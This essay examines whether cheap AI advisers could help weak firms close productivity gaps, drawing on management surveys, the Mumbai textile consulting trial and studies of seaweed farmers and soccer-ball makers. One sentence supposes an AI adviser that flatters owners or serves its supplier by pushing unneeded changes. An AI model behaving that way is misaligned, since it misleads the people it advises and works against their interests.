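# Can AI advisors close productivity gaps between firms, and who would they serve?

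## Productivity gaps and how management is measured

A productivity gap is the difference in output per unit of input between strong and weak firms in the same industry. Economists have found large gaps in many industries and countries, and they attribute them partly to management practices, the routine ways firms monitor work, set targets and handle staff, such as recording defects or reviewing performance. Many of these practices have been common knowledge for decades, but many firms still don't use them. Consultants can teach them, but most small firms will not pay what consultants charge. An AI adviser, a language model that a firm's owner or manager consults about running the business, costs very little. Whether such advisers could help weak firms catch up, and whose interests the advice would serve, depends first on what the gaps consist of and why they last.

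### How far apart firms are

Labour productivity is output per worker or per hour worked. A bakery with better ovens does well on this measure even if it organises its work no better than other bakeries. Total factor productivity (TFP) is output relative to all measured inputs together, so it accounts for the ovens. If two bakeries have the same staff, ovens and flour, and one bakes twice as many loaves, its TFP is twice as high. TFP is a residual, so it reflects good management but also luck, unrecorded differences in skill and errors in the data.

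Economists describe the spread in productivity within an industry by comparing the plant at the 90th percentile with the one at the 10th. In narrow US manufacturing industries, Chad Syverson found an average difference of 0.651 in the logarithm of total factor productivity (TFP). Since e^0.651 is 1.92, the more productive plant makes almost twice as much from the same measured inputs. In an industry where the gap is one standard deviation above the average, the ratio is about 2.3. The spread in labour productivity is wider, at about four to one, and Bloom and Van Reenen point out in *Why do management practices differ across firms and countries?* that differences in inputs such as capital account for only half of it.

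Large productivity gaps can exist even between plants that are very similar. *What Do Managers Do?* (Gibbons and Henderson, 2012) describes a study by Chew and colleagues of 41 units of a single American food business, which used essentially the same technology to make nearly identical products for similar customers. The best unit was three times as productive as the worst, and still twice as productive after the researchers allowed for local labour markets, unions, the age of the equipment and several other factors.

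China and India show larger gaps, with average ratios above 5:1 between the 90th and 10th percentiles, according to Hsieh and Klenow. As NBER's *Productivity and Misallocation* explains, these gaps are in revenue productivity, which is physical productivity multiplied by price, so a firm that can charge more looks more productive. In *Misallocation and Manufacturing TFP in China and India* (2008), Hsieh and Klenow interpret the gaps mainly as a sign that labour and capital are in the wrong firms. They calculated that reallocating both until the spread matched that of the US would raise manufacturing TFP by 30–50% in China and 40–60% in India. These gains would come from reallocation rather than advice. Bils, Klenow and Ruane add that some of the measured gaps may not be real differences between firms.

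Is the gap growing? The best official figures are in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *How does productivity vary by establishment?* (2024), which covers all 86 US manufacturing industries at the same level of detail from 1987 to 2021. The Bureau's headline comparison is between the 75th and 25th percentiles, a narrower band than Syverson's. Converted from logarithms into ratios, the averages across industries are:

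| Measure | 1987 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Labour productivity, all plants counted equally | 2.34 | 2.60 |
| Labour productivity, plants weighted by hours worked | 2.13 | 2.55 |
| TFP, all plants counted equally | 1.59 | 1.70 |
| TFP, plants weighted by inputs | 1.58 | 1.63 |

The gap has grown on every measure, though only modestly for TFP, where it was no wider in 2021 than in 2008. The hours-weighted gap in labour productivity kept widening after 2008, and industries where productivity was already unequal accounted for most of its growth over the whole period. The Bureau warns against reading much into short-term swings, because plants rotate in and out of the sample. The series stops before AI advisers came into wide use, so it can serve only as a baseline.

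### How the World Management Survey works

Economists long doubted that management explained much of the productivity gap between firms. Bloom (2011), in *Does Management Matter?*, gives two reasons. The first is that competition should drive badly run firms out of business, so any remaining differences in management should be sensible responses to local conditions. Where wages are low, for example, repairing defects may be cheaper than preventing them. The second is that management seemed too complicated to measure.

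The World Management Survey, which researchers at the London School of Economics, Stanford, Harvard and elsewhere run, was an attempt to measure it anyway. According to the World Management Survey's *Management Matters* (2023), its interviewers have spoken to over 30,000 managers in more than 40 countries, in manufacturing, retail, healthcare and education. A manufacturing interview is a phone call of 45 to 60 minutes with a plant manager. It covers 18 practices:

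| Area | Practices |
|---|---|
| Operations | Introducing modern (lean) production methods; the reasons for introducing them |
| Monitoring | Documenting and fixing problems; tracking performance; reviewing it; the quality of review meetings; consequences when a plan fails |
| Targets | Balance of financial and other targets; links between company and individual goals; time horizon; difficulty; clarity |
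| People | Priority given to talent; rewards for performance; dealing with poor performers; promotion; what the firm offers recruits; keeping the best staff |

The World Management Survey's *WMS Methodology* describes how interviewers score each management practice from 1 (worst) to 5 (best). Managers asked directly whether their plant tracks its performance will say yes, so interviewers use open questions and ask for descriptions and examples until a score is clear. Managers do not know that the interviewer is scoring their answers against a grid. A colleague silently listens to some of the calls and scores them separately, so that the two can compare scores. Interviewers typically know nothing about the firm in advance, as Scur, Sadun and colleagues (2021) explain in *World Management Survey at 18*. Between 40 and 50% of the firms they approach agree to take part, which is high for a business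 survey. Each interview costs $300 to $500.

Performance tracking, the fourth practice in the World Management Survey's *2010 Manufacturing Survey Instrument* (2010), shows how the grid works. The interviewer asks which indicators the plant uses, how often they are measured, who sees them, and whether a visitor walking through the factory could tell how it was doing. A plant scores 1 if its measures do not directly show whether it is meeting its overall objectives and its tracking is ad hoc, with some processes untracked. It scores 3 if it formally tracks most key indicators and senior management oversees the tracking. It scores 5 if it tracks performance continuously and shares the results with all staff, both by word of mouth and through charts and other visual displays.

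The overall score is essentially an average of the 18 practice scores. Averaging is reasonable because these scores tend to rise and fall together. In the survey's manufacturing data, a single underlying factor accounts for 47% of the variation in all the answers.

The score has limits that matter for judging advice. It leaves out pricing, marketing, finance and innovation, so a firm can score 5 on every practice and still charge the wrong price. The manufacturing sample covers firms with 50 to 5,000 employees, which excludes the corner shop and the three-person workshop. The scoring also reflects a particular view of good management. Firms get the top score for dealing with poor performers if they move them out, or into less critical roles, as soon as a weakness shows, and the top score for company goals if they focus on shareholder value. Consultants and industry experts chose the practices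 because they expected them to improve performance, so a high score doesn't show whether the practices are also good for workers.

### What the scores go with

Higher management scores go with better results almost everywhere. In the World Management Survey data, a firm that scores one point higher has, on average, 6% higher sales per employee, a return on capital of 11.5% instead of 8.7%, and sales growth of 7.9% instead of 5.6%. A full point is a large difference, about twice the gap between the lowest-scoring ownership type, firms whose founder is still chief executive (2.48 on average), and the highest, private-equity firms (2.97).

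In *The international empirics of management*, Scur, Ohlmacher and colleagues (2024) used a cheaper written questionnaire in 14 countries, from Denmark to Pakistan. Firms with more structured management were larger, made more profit, exported more often and had higher revenue per worker. The link with productivity was positive in every country with the data, though noisy in some, including China. An LSE summary of the US census results reports that firms with higher scores are also more likely to expand and less likely to fail.

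Estimates of management's share of the productivity gap range from about a fifth to a third, and the newer ones are lower. Bloom, Sadun and Van Reenen (2016), in *Management as a Technology?*, attribute about 30% of differences in total factor productivity to management, both between countries and between firms in the same country. Bloom, Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2019), in *What Drives Differences in Management Practices?*, surveyed about 35,000 US plants in each of two waves and estimated that management accounts for more than 20% of the variation in productivity. That share is at least as large as the share explained by research spending, information technology or workers' skills.

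*Management and Firm Dynamism* (Sadun, Schuh and colleagues, 2025), which replaces the 2016 paper, gives the latest cross-country estimate of management's share of productivity gaps. With large firms weighted more heavily, the average country's management score is about 1.17 standard deviations below that of the US. One standard deviation corresponds to roughly 10% in productivity, which implies a shortfall of 11.7%. The total productivity gap with the US averages 62%, so management accounts for a little under a fifth of it.

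These shares put a rough limit on what better management could do. If management accounts for a fifth of the gap (in logarithms) behind Syverson's ratio of 1.92, bringing every plant to the same standard of management would reduce the ratio to about 1.68. If the share is a third, the ratio would fall to about 1.54. That would be a very large gain by the standards of economic policy, but most of the gap would remain. Advice on pricing or products could add to the gain, since the management scores do not cover those.

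All of this assumes that management causes the difference in output, which a correlation cannot establish. Profitable firms may have the time and money to set up review meetings, in which case success produces the good score. An able chief executive or a skilled workforce may also produce both the success and the score. The link survives when researchers allow for industry, skills, competition and ownership, and when they follow the same firms over time, but they can only allow for what they have measured. If half of the 10% in the calculation above reflected better chief executives, management's share of the gap would halve too. The strongest support for the 10% figure is a consulting experiment with Indian textile firms, which found an effect of about that size.

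### What a randomized trial can show

A randomized trial deals with the problem by choosing at random which firms receive help. The two groups should then be alike at the start, even in things nobody measured, so researchers can credit later differences to the help. The average effect is the difference in mean outcome between firms offered help and firms not offered it. A subgroup effect is the same difference within one kind of firm, such as those with low baseline performance, which were doing badly before the trial. Subgroup effects matter more for productivity gaps, because a gap narrows only if weak firms gain more than strong ones. An adviser that raises every firm's output by 10% has a good average effect but leaves the ratio between strong and weak firms unchanged. An average effect of zero can hide a gain for one group and a loss for the other. Differences between subgroups are also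 hard to detect. A trial split into two equal halves needs about four times as many firms to measure the difference between the two halves' effects as precisely as the overall average effect. Researchers who try many ways of dividing the firms will also find some striking difference by luck, so subgroups named before the trial deserve more trust than those found afterwards.

### Why good practices do not spread

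If the practices pay, firms without them are leaving money on the table. Gibbons and Henderson sort the explanations into four:

- **Perception.** Managers do not see that their firm is behind. Most of those in the World Management Survey overrate their own firm's practices.
- **Inspiration.** They know they are behind but not what to do about it.
- **Motivation.** They know what to do but have too little reason to do it. An owner with a comfortable living and few competitors may be in this position.
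- **Implementation.** They know what to do and are trying hard, and still cannot get the organisation to do it.

Gibbons and Henderson focus mainly on implementation. Toyota asked its production workers to keep improving the production process. No contract can specify what that means on a given day, and no court could check whether a worker had done it. The arrangement relies on a shared understanding, and workers point out problems because they trust managers not to use the information against them. Competitors have known about Toyota's methods for decades, but many have tried and failed to copy them. Similarly, the US census survey found that about 40% of the variation in management practices is between plants of the same firm, where better practices are presumably no secret. Some of those plants may need different practices because they do different work, but ignorance is unlikely to fully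 explain the rest of the variation.

Those who think firms lack knowledge emphasize perception and inspiration, problems a cheap adviser could plausibly fix by telling owners where they stand and what to do next. Those who think firms lack the means to act emphasize implementation and, to some extent, motivation, and they expect good advice to go unused. The view that advice serves whoever controls the adviser applies across these problems. A flattering adviser could make perception worse, and one that answers to its supplier or to the owner could push changes that the firm does not need or that its workers have good reason to resist.

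## The view that firms lack knowledge, so cheap advice would help them catch up

People who hold this view think weak firms stay weak mainly because their owners don't know what better firms do, or don't believe it would pay in their own business. A good consultant can fix both problems, and a large firm soon earns back the fee. A small firm would take decades, because the same hours of advice cost it as much but bring a smaller gain. An AI adviser removes most of the fee. The firms furthest behind should then gain most, since they have the most to learn.

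The main evidence comes from an experiment in which Bloom, working with Benn Eifert, Aprajit Mahajan, David McKenzie and John Roberts, gave free consulting to randomly chosen textile plants near Mumbai. The experiment began in 2008, long before language models could advise firms, so applying its results to AI advisors requires a separate argument.

### Seventeen textile firms

The researchers started with 66 firms of 100 to 1,000 employees, according to the Innovation Growth Lab, which keeps a database of business trials. Consultants phoned these firms to offer free help. Thirty-four were interested, and 17, with 28 plants between them, agreed to commit at least a day a week of their senior managers' time. The results therefore describe owners who were willing to listen, and nobody knows how the other 49 firms would have responded to the same advice.

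*Do Management Interventions Last?*, the follow-up to the experiment by Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues (2018), reports that the average firm in the experiment had about 270 employees and annual sales of $7.5 million, which put it in the top 1% of Indian manufacturers by both measures. All the firms were owned and managed by families, and the average firm had been operating for 20 years.

*Increasing Firm Productivity through Management Consulting Services in India*, a summary by J-PAL, a research centre that promotes randomized trials, describes badly organised textile factories with dirty floors and no formal system for storing yarn and spare parts. Oil stains, broken threads and wrong colours were so common that checking and mending cloth took up 19% of the factories' labour. Before the experiment, 93% of the treated plants recorded defects, but only 29% monitored them daily or by type,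 and none had a standard way of analysing the records and acting on them.

The consultants, from a leading international firm, focused on 38 practices that are standard in American, European and Japanese factories. The practices cover factory operations, quality, inventory, staff, and sales and orders. They include maintaining looms before they break, recording defects by type, clearing out old stock and linking pay to performance. The researchers counted each practice as in use or not, so a plant's score is the share of the 38 that it used.

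All the plants in the experiment received a diagnosis, but only the treated ones received help in acting on it:

| Phase | What the consultants did | Treated plants | Control plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis (one month) | Assessed practices, set up measurement of output, quality, stock and energy use, and recommended changes | About 15 days | About 15 days |
| Implementation (four months) | Worked with managers to introduce the practices, adjust them and make them routine | About 15 days a month | None |
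| Measurement (until November 2011) | Collected data and gave light advice in return | About 1.5 days a month | About 1.5 days a month |

The treatment group had 11 firms, with 14 plants in the experiment, and the control group had six firms. Treated plants received an average of 781 hours of consulting in total, and control plants received 273.

Many directors were sceptical at first. The consultants often began with the easiest changes to quality and inventory in one part of the factory. When these worked, they extended them to the rest of the plant and moved on to harder changes in operations and staffing.

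### The effects in the first year

By August 2010 the treated plants had raised their use of the 38 practices by 37.8 percentage points, or about 14 practices. The control plants had raised theirs by 12 points, or between four and five practices. More than 100 textile plants around Mumbai that took no part in the project did not, on average, change their practices between 2008 and 2011.

Output in the treated plants rose by 9.4% relative to the control plants. The treated plants also scrapped less cloth, and their looms stood idle less often because workers maintained them routinely and managers tracked breakdowns. J-PAL's summary of the trial reports that defects fell by roughly half, but the Innovation Growth Lab's summary reports that they fell by about a third and that inventory fell by about a sixth.

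Output rose by 9.4% and TFP by 16.6%, which implies that the plants used about 6% less input (1.094 divided by 1.166 is 0.94). Much of the saving came from holding less stock and paying fewer people to mend faulty cloth. The researchers estimated that the changes added about $325,000 a year to each treated plant's profits. Within three years, the treated firms had opened more new plants than the control firms.

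With only seventeen firms in the sample, the direction of the results is more reliable than the exact percentages. But all the treated plants improved their practices, so the average does not depend on one or two successes.

### Why the owners had not done it already

Recording defects and servicing looms could add $325,000 a year, yet these firms had gone without such practices for two decades. Bloom and his co-authors conclude that the main barrier was a lack of information. Owners knew about simple, widespread practices, such as measuring defects, machine downtime and stock, but apparently did not believe that these would raise profits. Many had never heard of less common ones, such as daily factory meetings or written operating procedures. J-PAL rightly calls this evidence speculative. The experiment randomly varied how much help a plant received, not what its owner believed, so the explanation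 rests on the researchers' reading of the firms.

The treated firms' later behaviour fits this view, though. Some of them had other plants where the consultants never worked, and directors copied the new practices there on their own. Use of the 38 practices in those plants rose by 17.5 percentage points by August 2010, more than in the control plants, which had received a month of professional diagnosis. If these firms had lacked the money or staff to change, their directors could not have done this. Treated firms also went on to hire more consultants at their own expense, mostly local specialists in fabrics, looms or marketing, apparently because they had learned that advice can be worth paying for.

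Competition had not driven the badly run mills out of business either. In the published paper, Bloom and co-authors argue that these mills survived because managers' time was scarce. A good firm can replace a bad one only by growing, and growth requires more supervision from the top. Every director in these firms came from the owning family, so the number of capable relatives presumably limited a firm's size, even if its production was efficient.

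When the researchers returned in 2017, the only firm closing was in the treatment group, and the reasons had little to do with how it was managed. Its owner had died, no close male relative could take over, and his widow was selling the site, which was worth more as housing.

Good practices did not spread between firms either. No control firm told the researchers it had learned anything from a treated one, although the industry is concentrated in a few towns. This supports the case for cheap advice, because if knowledge spreads easily inside a firm but hardly at all between rivals, an outside adviser that anyone can consult would supply knowledge that the market does not.

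### What remained in 2017

Consultants at one leading firm used to assume that improvements like these last about three years. Bloom and colleagues returned to the firms in January 2017, about seven years after the implementation phase, and all 17 agreed to take part again. Before the visits, the seven members of the research and consulting team each predicted the scores, and on average they expected larger declines than they found.

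| Share of the 38 practices in use | 2008 | 2011 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated plants | 25% | 60% | 46% |
| Control plants | 28% | 40% | 32% |
| Other plants of the treated firms | not given | 43% | 47% |

By 2017, the treated plants had lost 40% of their gain and the control plants 66% of theirs. The treated plants' lead in raw scores narrowed from 20 percentage points to 14, but after adjusting for each plant's 2008 score, the researchers estimated almost the same effect in both years: 20.6 points in 2011 and 19.7 in 2017. The lasting lead counts against the idea that the practices were unsuitable for Indian conditions and that owners were sensible to ignore them. If that were so, the treated firms should have fallen back to the control firms' level. But every treated plant scored lower in 2017 than in 2011, which counts against the hope that good management leads to further improvement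 on its own.

Fourteen of the 38 practices survived in every plant that had adopted them. The most durable were recording defects by type, monitoring and disposing of old stock, and preventive maintenance. These practices had produced the quickest gains in quality and inventory. Plants were most likely to drop displays, such as written weaving procedures on the wall or charts of each weaver's efficiency, and work that needed a manager's attention every day, such as monitoring defects and meeting to discuss them. Daily routines that kept the machines running mostly survived.

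In the treated plants, 16.7% of all practices had lapsed since 2011, and directors and plant managers attributed well over half of that to the arrival of a new plant manager. Across all the plants, 12.4% had lapsed. They attributed 3.6 percentage points of that to directors becoming too busy with other business, and 4.2 points to firms deciding that a practice was not worth having.

The effect of a new manager can support either side. If new managers dropped practices because nobody had explained them, the problem is a lack of knowledge, and an AI adviser that stays when the manager leaves would be a good remedy. If the old managers had kept the practices going by insisting on them every morning, an adviser could remind the new managers about them but could not enforce them. The researchers were unable to trace the managers who had left, so the evidence does not show which explanation is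 right.

The follow-up also estimates that output per worker was 35% higher in treated firms than in control firms by 2017. This figure is less reliable than those from the first year because the researchers had no money to collect output data again. They instead counted looms per employee, which were 51% higher in treated firms, and converted that into output per worker using a 2011 survey of 113 local firms. Treated firms seem to have had more looms and fewer workers, but neither difference is statistically significant on its own. The abstract of the published version, Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues (2020), reports the lasting gap in practices but does not mention one in performance.

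Plants that began with worse management did not adopt more practices than those that began with better management. All the firms were weak by international standards, so the experiment did narrow the gap between them and well-run factories abroad, but there is no sign that the weakest firms in the group gained most.

### What advice costs and what it returns

The consultancy charged the project $75,000 per treated plant, half its normal rate. It estimated that a firm buying the same service would have paid about $250,000. Doubling $75,000 gives only $150,000, so the higher figure is the cautious one. PEDL (2017), a research programme on private enterprise in poor countries, compares the $250,000 cost with the $325,000 in extra profit. It gives both figures per firm, while the follow-up gives profit per plant, but most treated firms had only one plant in the experiment.

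On these numbers, a firm recovers the fee in about nine months and is $75,000 ahead after a year. The follow-up reports a one-year return of 130%, which is the extra profit divided by the fee. After subtracting the fee, the first-year return is 30%, and any gains in later years are profit.

A firm a hundredth the size of the Mumbai mills would have about three employees and sales of $75,000, which would make it much more like the small businesses in a Kenyan trial of an AI adviser. If the benefit of better management shrinks in proportion to size, it would be worth $3,250 a year to this firm. The consultant's fee would shrink less, because a visit to a small workshop still takes a day. At $250,000 for 781 hours, consulting costs about $320 an hour, so the first year's gain would buy about ten hours, whereas the diagnosis in Mumbai took 15 days.

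The sums look very different for an adviser that costs, say, $20 a month:

| A firm that stands to gain $3,250 a year | Cost | Time to recover it |
|---|---|---|
| The full consulting package | $250,000 | 77 years |
| A tenth of the consulting hours | $25,000 | Nearly 8 years |
| An AI adviser for a year, if as good as the consultants | $240 | 4 weeks |

The AI adviser would cover its cost even if it achieved only a thirteenth of what the consultants did. The economic case rests mainly on this, and it holds even if the assumptions change a lot. For example, even at the project's discounted rate, the small firm's first-year gain would buy only 34 hours of a consultant's time.

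Two of the assumptions are doubtful, however. The first is that benefits shrink in proportion to firm size, when they may shrink faster. An owner who works beside two employees already sees every defect and needs no daily meeting to hear about them, so many of the 38 practices would bring little. Bloom and colleagues also cite two studies of smaller firms that received light consulting and gradually abandoned the new practices over the next three years. The second assumption is that the subscription is the main cost. The Mumbai firms committed at least a day a week of senior managers' time. For the owner of a three-person business, a day a week for five months is more than 20 working days. If a day is worth $50, that is over $1,000, several times the price of the adviser.

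### Who makes the case for AI

The World Bank is the most prominent institution to make a version of this argument. Its *World Development Report 2026* argues that expertise is scarce in developing countries and that "small AI", meaning low-cost tools that work through text messages, voice calls and basic phones, can bring it to millions of people. The report expects AI to achieve in a decade what might otherwise take a century, partly because AI is spreading faster than earlier technologies. Steam engines took about 80 years to reach lower-income countries and the internet took 20, whereas middle-income countries produced half of ChatGPT's traffic within six months of its launch.

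Businesses are only one of the groups the Bank has in mind, and most of its examples of gains so far come from other areas: medical screening, weather forecasts for farmers and lesson plans for teachers. The Bank does not go as far as claiming that cheap advice is enough. Without reliable power, education, sound institutions and data in local languages, it expects the effect on productivity to come slowly. It also warns that a tool trained in rich countries may give advice that doesn't fit local norms.

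In *AI is becoming a first hire for small businesses* (2026), OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, says entrepreneurs use ChatGPT for things that might otherwise require consultants, extra staff or specialised software. Large companies have separate departments for marketing, finance and law, while a new founder may have to do all of that alone. OpenAI makes the limited claim that AI lowers the cost of "a first approximation" of many skills, which may help modest businesses start faster or survive. Helping firms start or survive is different from making weak firms more productive. If AI mainly keeps more marginal firms in business, the measured productivity gap could even widen.

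OpenAI estimates that at least four million people in the United States used ChatGPT in March 2026 to plan, start, run or grow a business. About 71% of them, or 2.8 million, already had a business. An automated classifier reviewed a month of messages from a random sample of more than 300,000 American users and counted only users whose messages clearly tied them to their own business or a specific idea for one (Wadman 2026, *Main Street Entrepreneurship, Powered by ChatGPT*). The sample covered only consumer accounts, so OpenAI treats four million as a lower bound. The estimate does not show how many firms use AI, because it counts people and would count two partners in the same shop twice.

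The uses matter more than the total. These are the five most common among people who already run a business:

| Use | Share of activity |
|---|---|
| Marketing and copywriting | 26% |
| Customer communication | 11% |
| Legal and compliance | 10% |
| Branding and identity | 9% |
| Sales and business development | 7% |

Much of this is writing that the owner would otherwise do or pay for. Legal questions and some marketing questions are requests for advice, but quality control, stock and performance tracking are not among the top five. Low cost has brought AI into very many small businesses, as the argument predicts, but there is little sign in the figures that owners are using it to learn the practices that separated good plants from bad ones in Mumbai. Owners who don't know that their stockroom is a problem are unlikely to ask about it.

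### The trouble with the control plants

The experiment also provides the best evidence against this view. Consultants spent a month in every control plant, free of charge, measuring its performance and telling its managers what was wrong and how to fix it. If ignorance had been the whole problem, this advice should have brought the control plants close to the treated ones, but they improved less than a third as much. They typically left out the more complex practices, such as daily quality meetings, formal monitoring and clearly defined roles, and by 2017 they had lost two-thirds of their gains.

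A supporter of cheap advice can reply that a third of the improvement is still worth having if it costs almost nothing. The treated plants' extra 26 percentage points went with a 16.6% rise in TFP, so if every practice contributes equally to productivity, the control plants' 12 points would be worth about 8%. That is a rough guess, because the control plants probably chose the easiest practices and no randomly chosen group went without a diagnosis. The 17% in the published paper measures what four months of hands-on help added to the diagnosis, not the value of advice compared with no advice.

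A better answer is that the control plants' directors had heard about the practices but did not believe in them. Directors of treated plants were persuaded after they watched a pilot succeed in their own factory, and the control plants had no such pilot. On this account, weak firms do lack knowledge, but of a kind that a list of recommendations cannot give them, which weakens the case for cheap advice. An AI adviser that only answers questions offers something much closer to the control plants' recommendations than to the treated plants' four months of help. It may offer less, since the consultants based their recommendations on 15 days of looking at the plant, and the adviser has to rely on what the owner thinks to mention.

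## The view that knowledge is not what holds firms back

Free recommendations did much less for the Mumbai mills than hands-on help. This doesn't surprise people who doubt that a lack of knowledge holds weak firms back, because they think the price of advice was never the main problem. An owner who believes the firm is well run won't look for advice, an owner who wants to stay in charge will ignore some of it, and workers who would lose from a change can block it on the shop floor. An AI adviser makes advice cheaper but doesn't remove these obstacles.

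### Owners who think the firm is fine

World Management Survey interviewers spend about an hour asking managers about their plant's practices, then ask them to rate their firm's management, excluding themselves, from 1 to 10, where 5 is average. Scur and colleagues report that most managers rate their firm too high. Bloom, Lemos and colleagues (2014) found in *The New Empirical Economics of Management* that many managers of well-run firms rate them too low, while many managers of badly run firms rate them too high.

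Managers' ratings of their own firms' management carry almost no information about performance. *Management and Productivity in the Private Sector* (Bloom, Lemos and colleagues, 2017) reports a correlation of 0.03 between these self-ratings and labour productivity, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Among the same firms, an interviewer's score one standard deviation higher is associated with about 15% higher TFP. So after an hour's conversation about a plant, an outsider can judge its management better than its own manager can.

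Some of these managers may be making a reasonable comparison with the wrong firms. Many mill owners near Mumbai told Bloom and his co-authors that they didn't need a quality control system because their quality was as good as that of other local firms, and they may well have been right about how they compared.

An owner like this has no reason to ask an AI adviser about defects. Most of the Mumbai firms that turned down free consulting said either that they did not need help with management or that it would take too much of their senior managers' time. Some may also have feared that outsiders would notice tax irregularities. None of these objections is about price. Firms did take up new practices more readily when business was bad, presumably because their owners then found it harder to believe that all was well. This slightly favours AI, because an adviser on the owner's phone is available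 when a crisis comes.

### What experienced people overlook

Even people who want to do better can miss what matters. The best evidence comes from *Learning Through Noticing* (Hanna, Mullainathan and Schwartzstein, 2014), which reports a field experiment with seaweed farmers in Nusa Penida, Indonesia. The farmers cut seaweed from the last harvest into pieces called pods, tie the pods to lines in shallow water and harvest them 35 to 40 days later. They had been doing this for 18 years on average, with several harvests a year, so they had had plenty of chances to learn.

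The researchers asked 489 farmers what they did and what they thought was best. They also measured the farmers' plots and calculated how much each practice varied from farmer to farmer (the standard deviation divided by the mean).

| Decision | Could not say what they do | Could not say what is best | Variation between farmers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of pods | 86% | 87% | 0.27 |
| Distance between lines | 1% | 2% | 0.13 |
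| Distance between pods | not given | 2% | 0.10 |

Nearly every farmer had views on spacing, but hardly any had a view on pod size. To find out whether pod size mattered, the researchers ran trials on the plots of 117 farmers. In one group, they sorted the pods each farmer had cut as usual into small, medium and large, and planted each size on separate lines. In the other, they planted pods of set weights, covering a wider range. Moving from a farmer's average size to his best one would typically have raised income by an estimated 7% in the first group and 38% in the second. The farmers' spacing was already about right. The best distance between pods was 15 cm for 80% of them, and most already used it.

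The farmers helped to plant, weigh and harvest the trial lines, so they saw all the raw results. When the researchers returned to measure the farmers' plots, they found no detectable change in pod size. They then gave each farmer a simple table of returns by pod size on his own plot and talked him through it. Two months later, the share of farmers who said they had changed a technique had risen by about 16 percentage points relative to farmers outside the trial, and their pods were about 7 grams heavier, against an average of 106 grams before the trial. The 7-gram estimate is uncertain. It is significant only at the 10% level and combines farmers whose results favored bigger pods with farmers whose results favored smaller ones. The difference between the two visits is more certain statistically (p = 0.003). The researchers did not measure incomes afterwards, so the gains of 7% and 38% are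 forecasts.

Hanna and colleagues explain the result with a model in which attention takes effort. Suppose a farmer thinks there is a 2% chance that pod size matters, and that if it does, getting it right is worth $100 a season. He expects to gain $2 a season from keeping track of it. If he values the effort of keeping track at $5, he sensibly ignores it. He then cuts pods of all sizes and doesn't remember which grew best, so nothing he sees can correct his guess, and he ignores pod size again the next season. If pod size does matter, he loses $95 a season, after subtracting the effort he saves, for as long as he farms. The loss depends on how much pod size matters, so saving a little effort can lead to a large loss. More experience doesn't help him, because he learns only about what he tracks.

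These farmers did lack knowledge, and a one-page table supplied some of it. The experiment counts against the narrower idea that people will find what they need once information is easy to get. A farmer who has never thought about pod size won't ask a chatbot about it. A chatbot also couldn't have worked out the answer from his records, because he had none. Somebody had to stand in the water and weigh the pods. Advice alone might not have persuaded him either. Only about 10% of the farmers said they would change their methods on the recommendation of a government or a charity, or on a friend's advice, whereas about 40% said they would after seeing results from other plots.

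### Owners who want to stay in charge

In the World Management Survey, firms that the founder's descendants both own and run score much worse than other firms, even allowing for size and age. Family-owned firms run by an outsider do much better. Family ownership therefore seems less of a problem than the choice of manager. Many families follow primogeniture, under which the eldest son takes over regardless of his ability.

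Lemos and Scur, as summarised by Scur and colleagues, found that when a chief executive hands over to a relative instead of a professional manager, the firm's management score ends up almost one standard deviation lower. At the Mumbai experiment's rate of about 10% in productivity per standard deviation, that choice would reduce the firm's output by nearly a tenth.

Firms that are already badly run might be more likely to keep management in the family, so family succession may not be the cause of their problems. In a Danish study that Bloom and colleagues describe, Bennedsen and co-authors addressed this by using the sex of the founder's first child, which is random but affects whether a relative takes over. With this method, family succession looked even more harmful than in a simple comparison, probably because families bring in outsiders when the firm is in trouble, which makes outside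 managers look worse than they are.

Competition does not necessarily put these firms out of business. Family firms tend to have little debt, and many bought their buildings and machines long ago. Such a firm can cover its running costs for years while earning less than its capital would earn elsewhere. The family is in effect giving up income to keep the business, and it may be happy to. If so, an adviser who recommends hiring a professional manager is suggesting something the owners have already considered and rejected.

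The Mumbai mills give some reason to doubt that owners' desire for control explains everything. At first their directors kept important decisions to themselves. But once the consultants had set up regular records of output and quality, the owners of treated plants gave their plant managers more say over hiring, investment and pay. Bloom and his co-authors attribute this largely to better information, because an owner who can check what a manager is doing takes less risk in trusting him. So at least part of the owners' earlier reluctance to delegate was a sensible precaution rather than a love of control. A manager who inherited his job may also be the kind who would benefit from an AI adviser, if he consults it.

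### Workers who would lose by the change

In the examples so far, the owner is the obstacle. *Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption* (Atkin, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2017) is about soccer-ball makers in Sialkot, Pakistan, where the owners stood to gain from a new technology and the workers were the obstacle. Workers there cut the 20 hexagons and 12 pentagons of a traditional ball from sheets of material (NBER, *Organizational Barriers to Adoption of New Technology*, 2015). The researchers invented a cutting method that wastes less material and gave it to a randomly chosen group of firms.

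The technique would have been profitable for nearly all the firms, and they received it for free, but after 15 months few were using it. According to J-PAL's summary of the trial, the researchers found that worker or manager ability, firm size and ball quality did not explain which firms adopted it.

The researchers' explanation is how firms pay their workers. Most pay cutters and printers by the piece, so these workers gain nothing from saving material. The new technique also slows them down, at least at first. Suppose a cutter normally finishes 100 balls' worth of panels a day but only 90 while learning the new technique. He loses a tenth of his pay, and the owner keeps the material he saves. The cutter has good reason to tell the owner that the technique is no good, and the owner, who doesn't cut panels himself, may believe him.

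To test this, the researchers ran a second experiment among the firms that already had the technique. They offered one cutter and one printer in each firm a single payment of about a month's earnings for demonstrating in front of the owner that they knew how to use it. For the cutter in the example, a month's earnings would cover ten months of lost pay. The payment was small for the firm, but it significantly raised adoption.

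This is the strongest single piece of evidence that firms can have a profitable idea in hand and fail to use it. Its implications for advice are less clear, for two reasons. First, the workers earned the payment by demonstrating the technique to the owner, which also showed the owner that it worked, so the experiment does not neatly separate the effect of the money from that of the demonstration. Second, the remedy was cheap enough for any owner to pay for, yet hardly any did, which suggests they had not worked out why the technique was failing. An adviser who asked how the cutters were paid might have been able to tell them why.

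Compensating the people who lose from a change is harder when the change is bigger. Bloom and colleagues point out that in principle a firm can always compensate them if the change is profitable, because there is more to share. In practice, they have to believe the promise of compensation. A cutter who shows he can work faster with the new tool may reasonably expect the owner to cut the piece rate next year.

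### Practices that rest on trust

*Relational Contracts and Organizational Capabilities* (Gibbons and Henderson, 2012) examines promises of this kind. A relational contract is an informal agreement that people keep because they would lose more later by breaking it than they would gain now. Toyota's understanding with its production workers is one example. At Lincoln Electric, an American manufacturer, bonuses work because managers and workers both think them fair, but no manual can define a fair bonus for a particular worker in a particular year. The drug company Merck asked its researchers to behave almost like academics, and working out what that meant day to day took many years.

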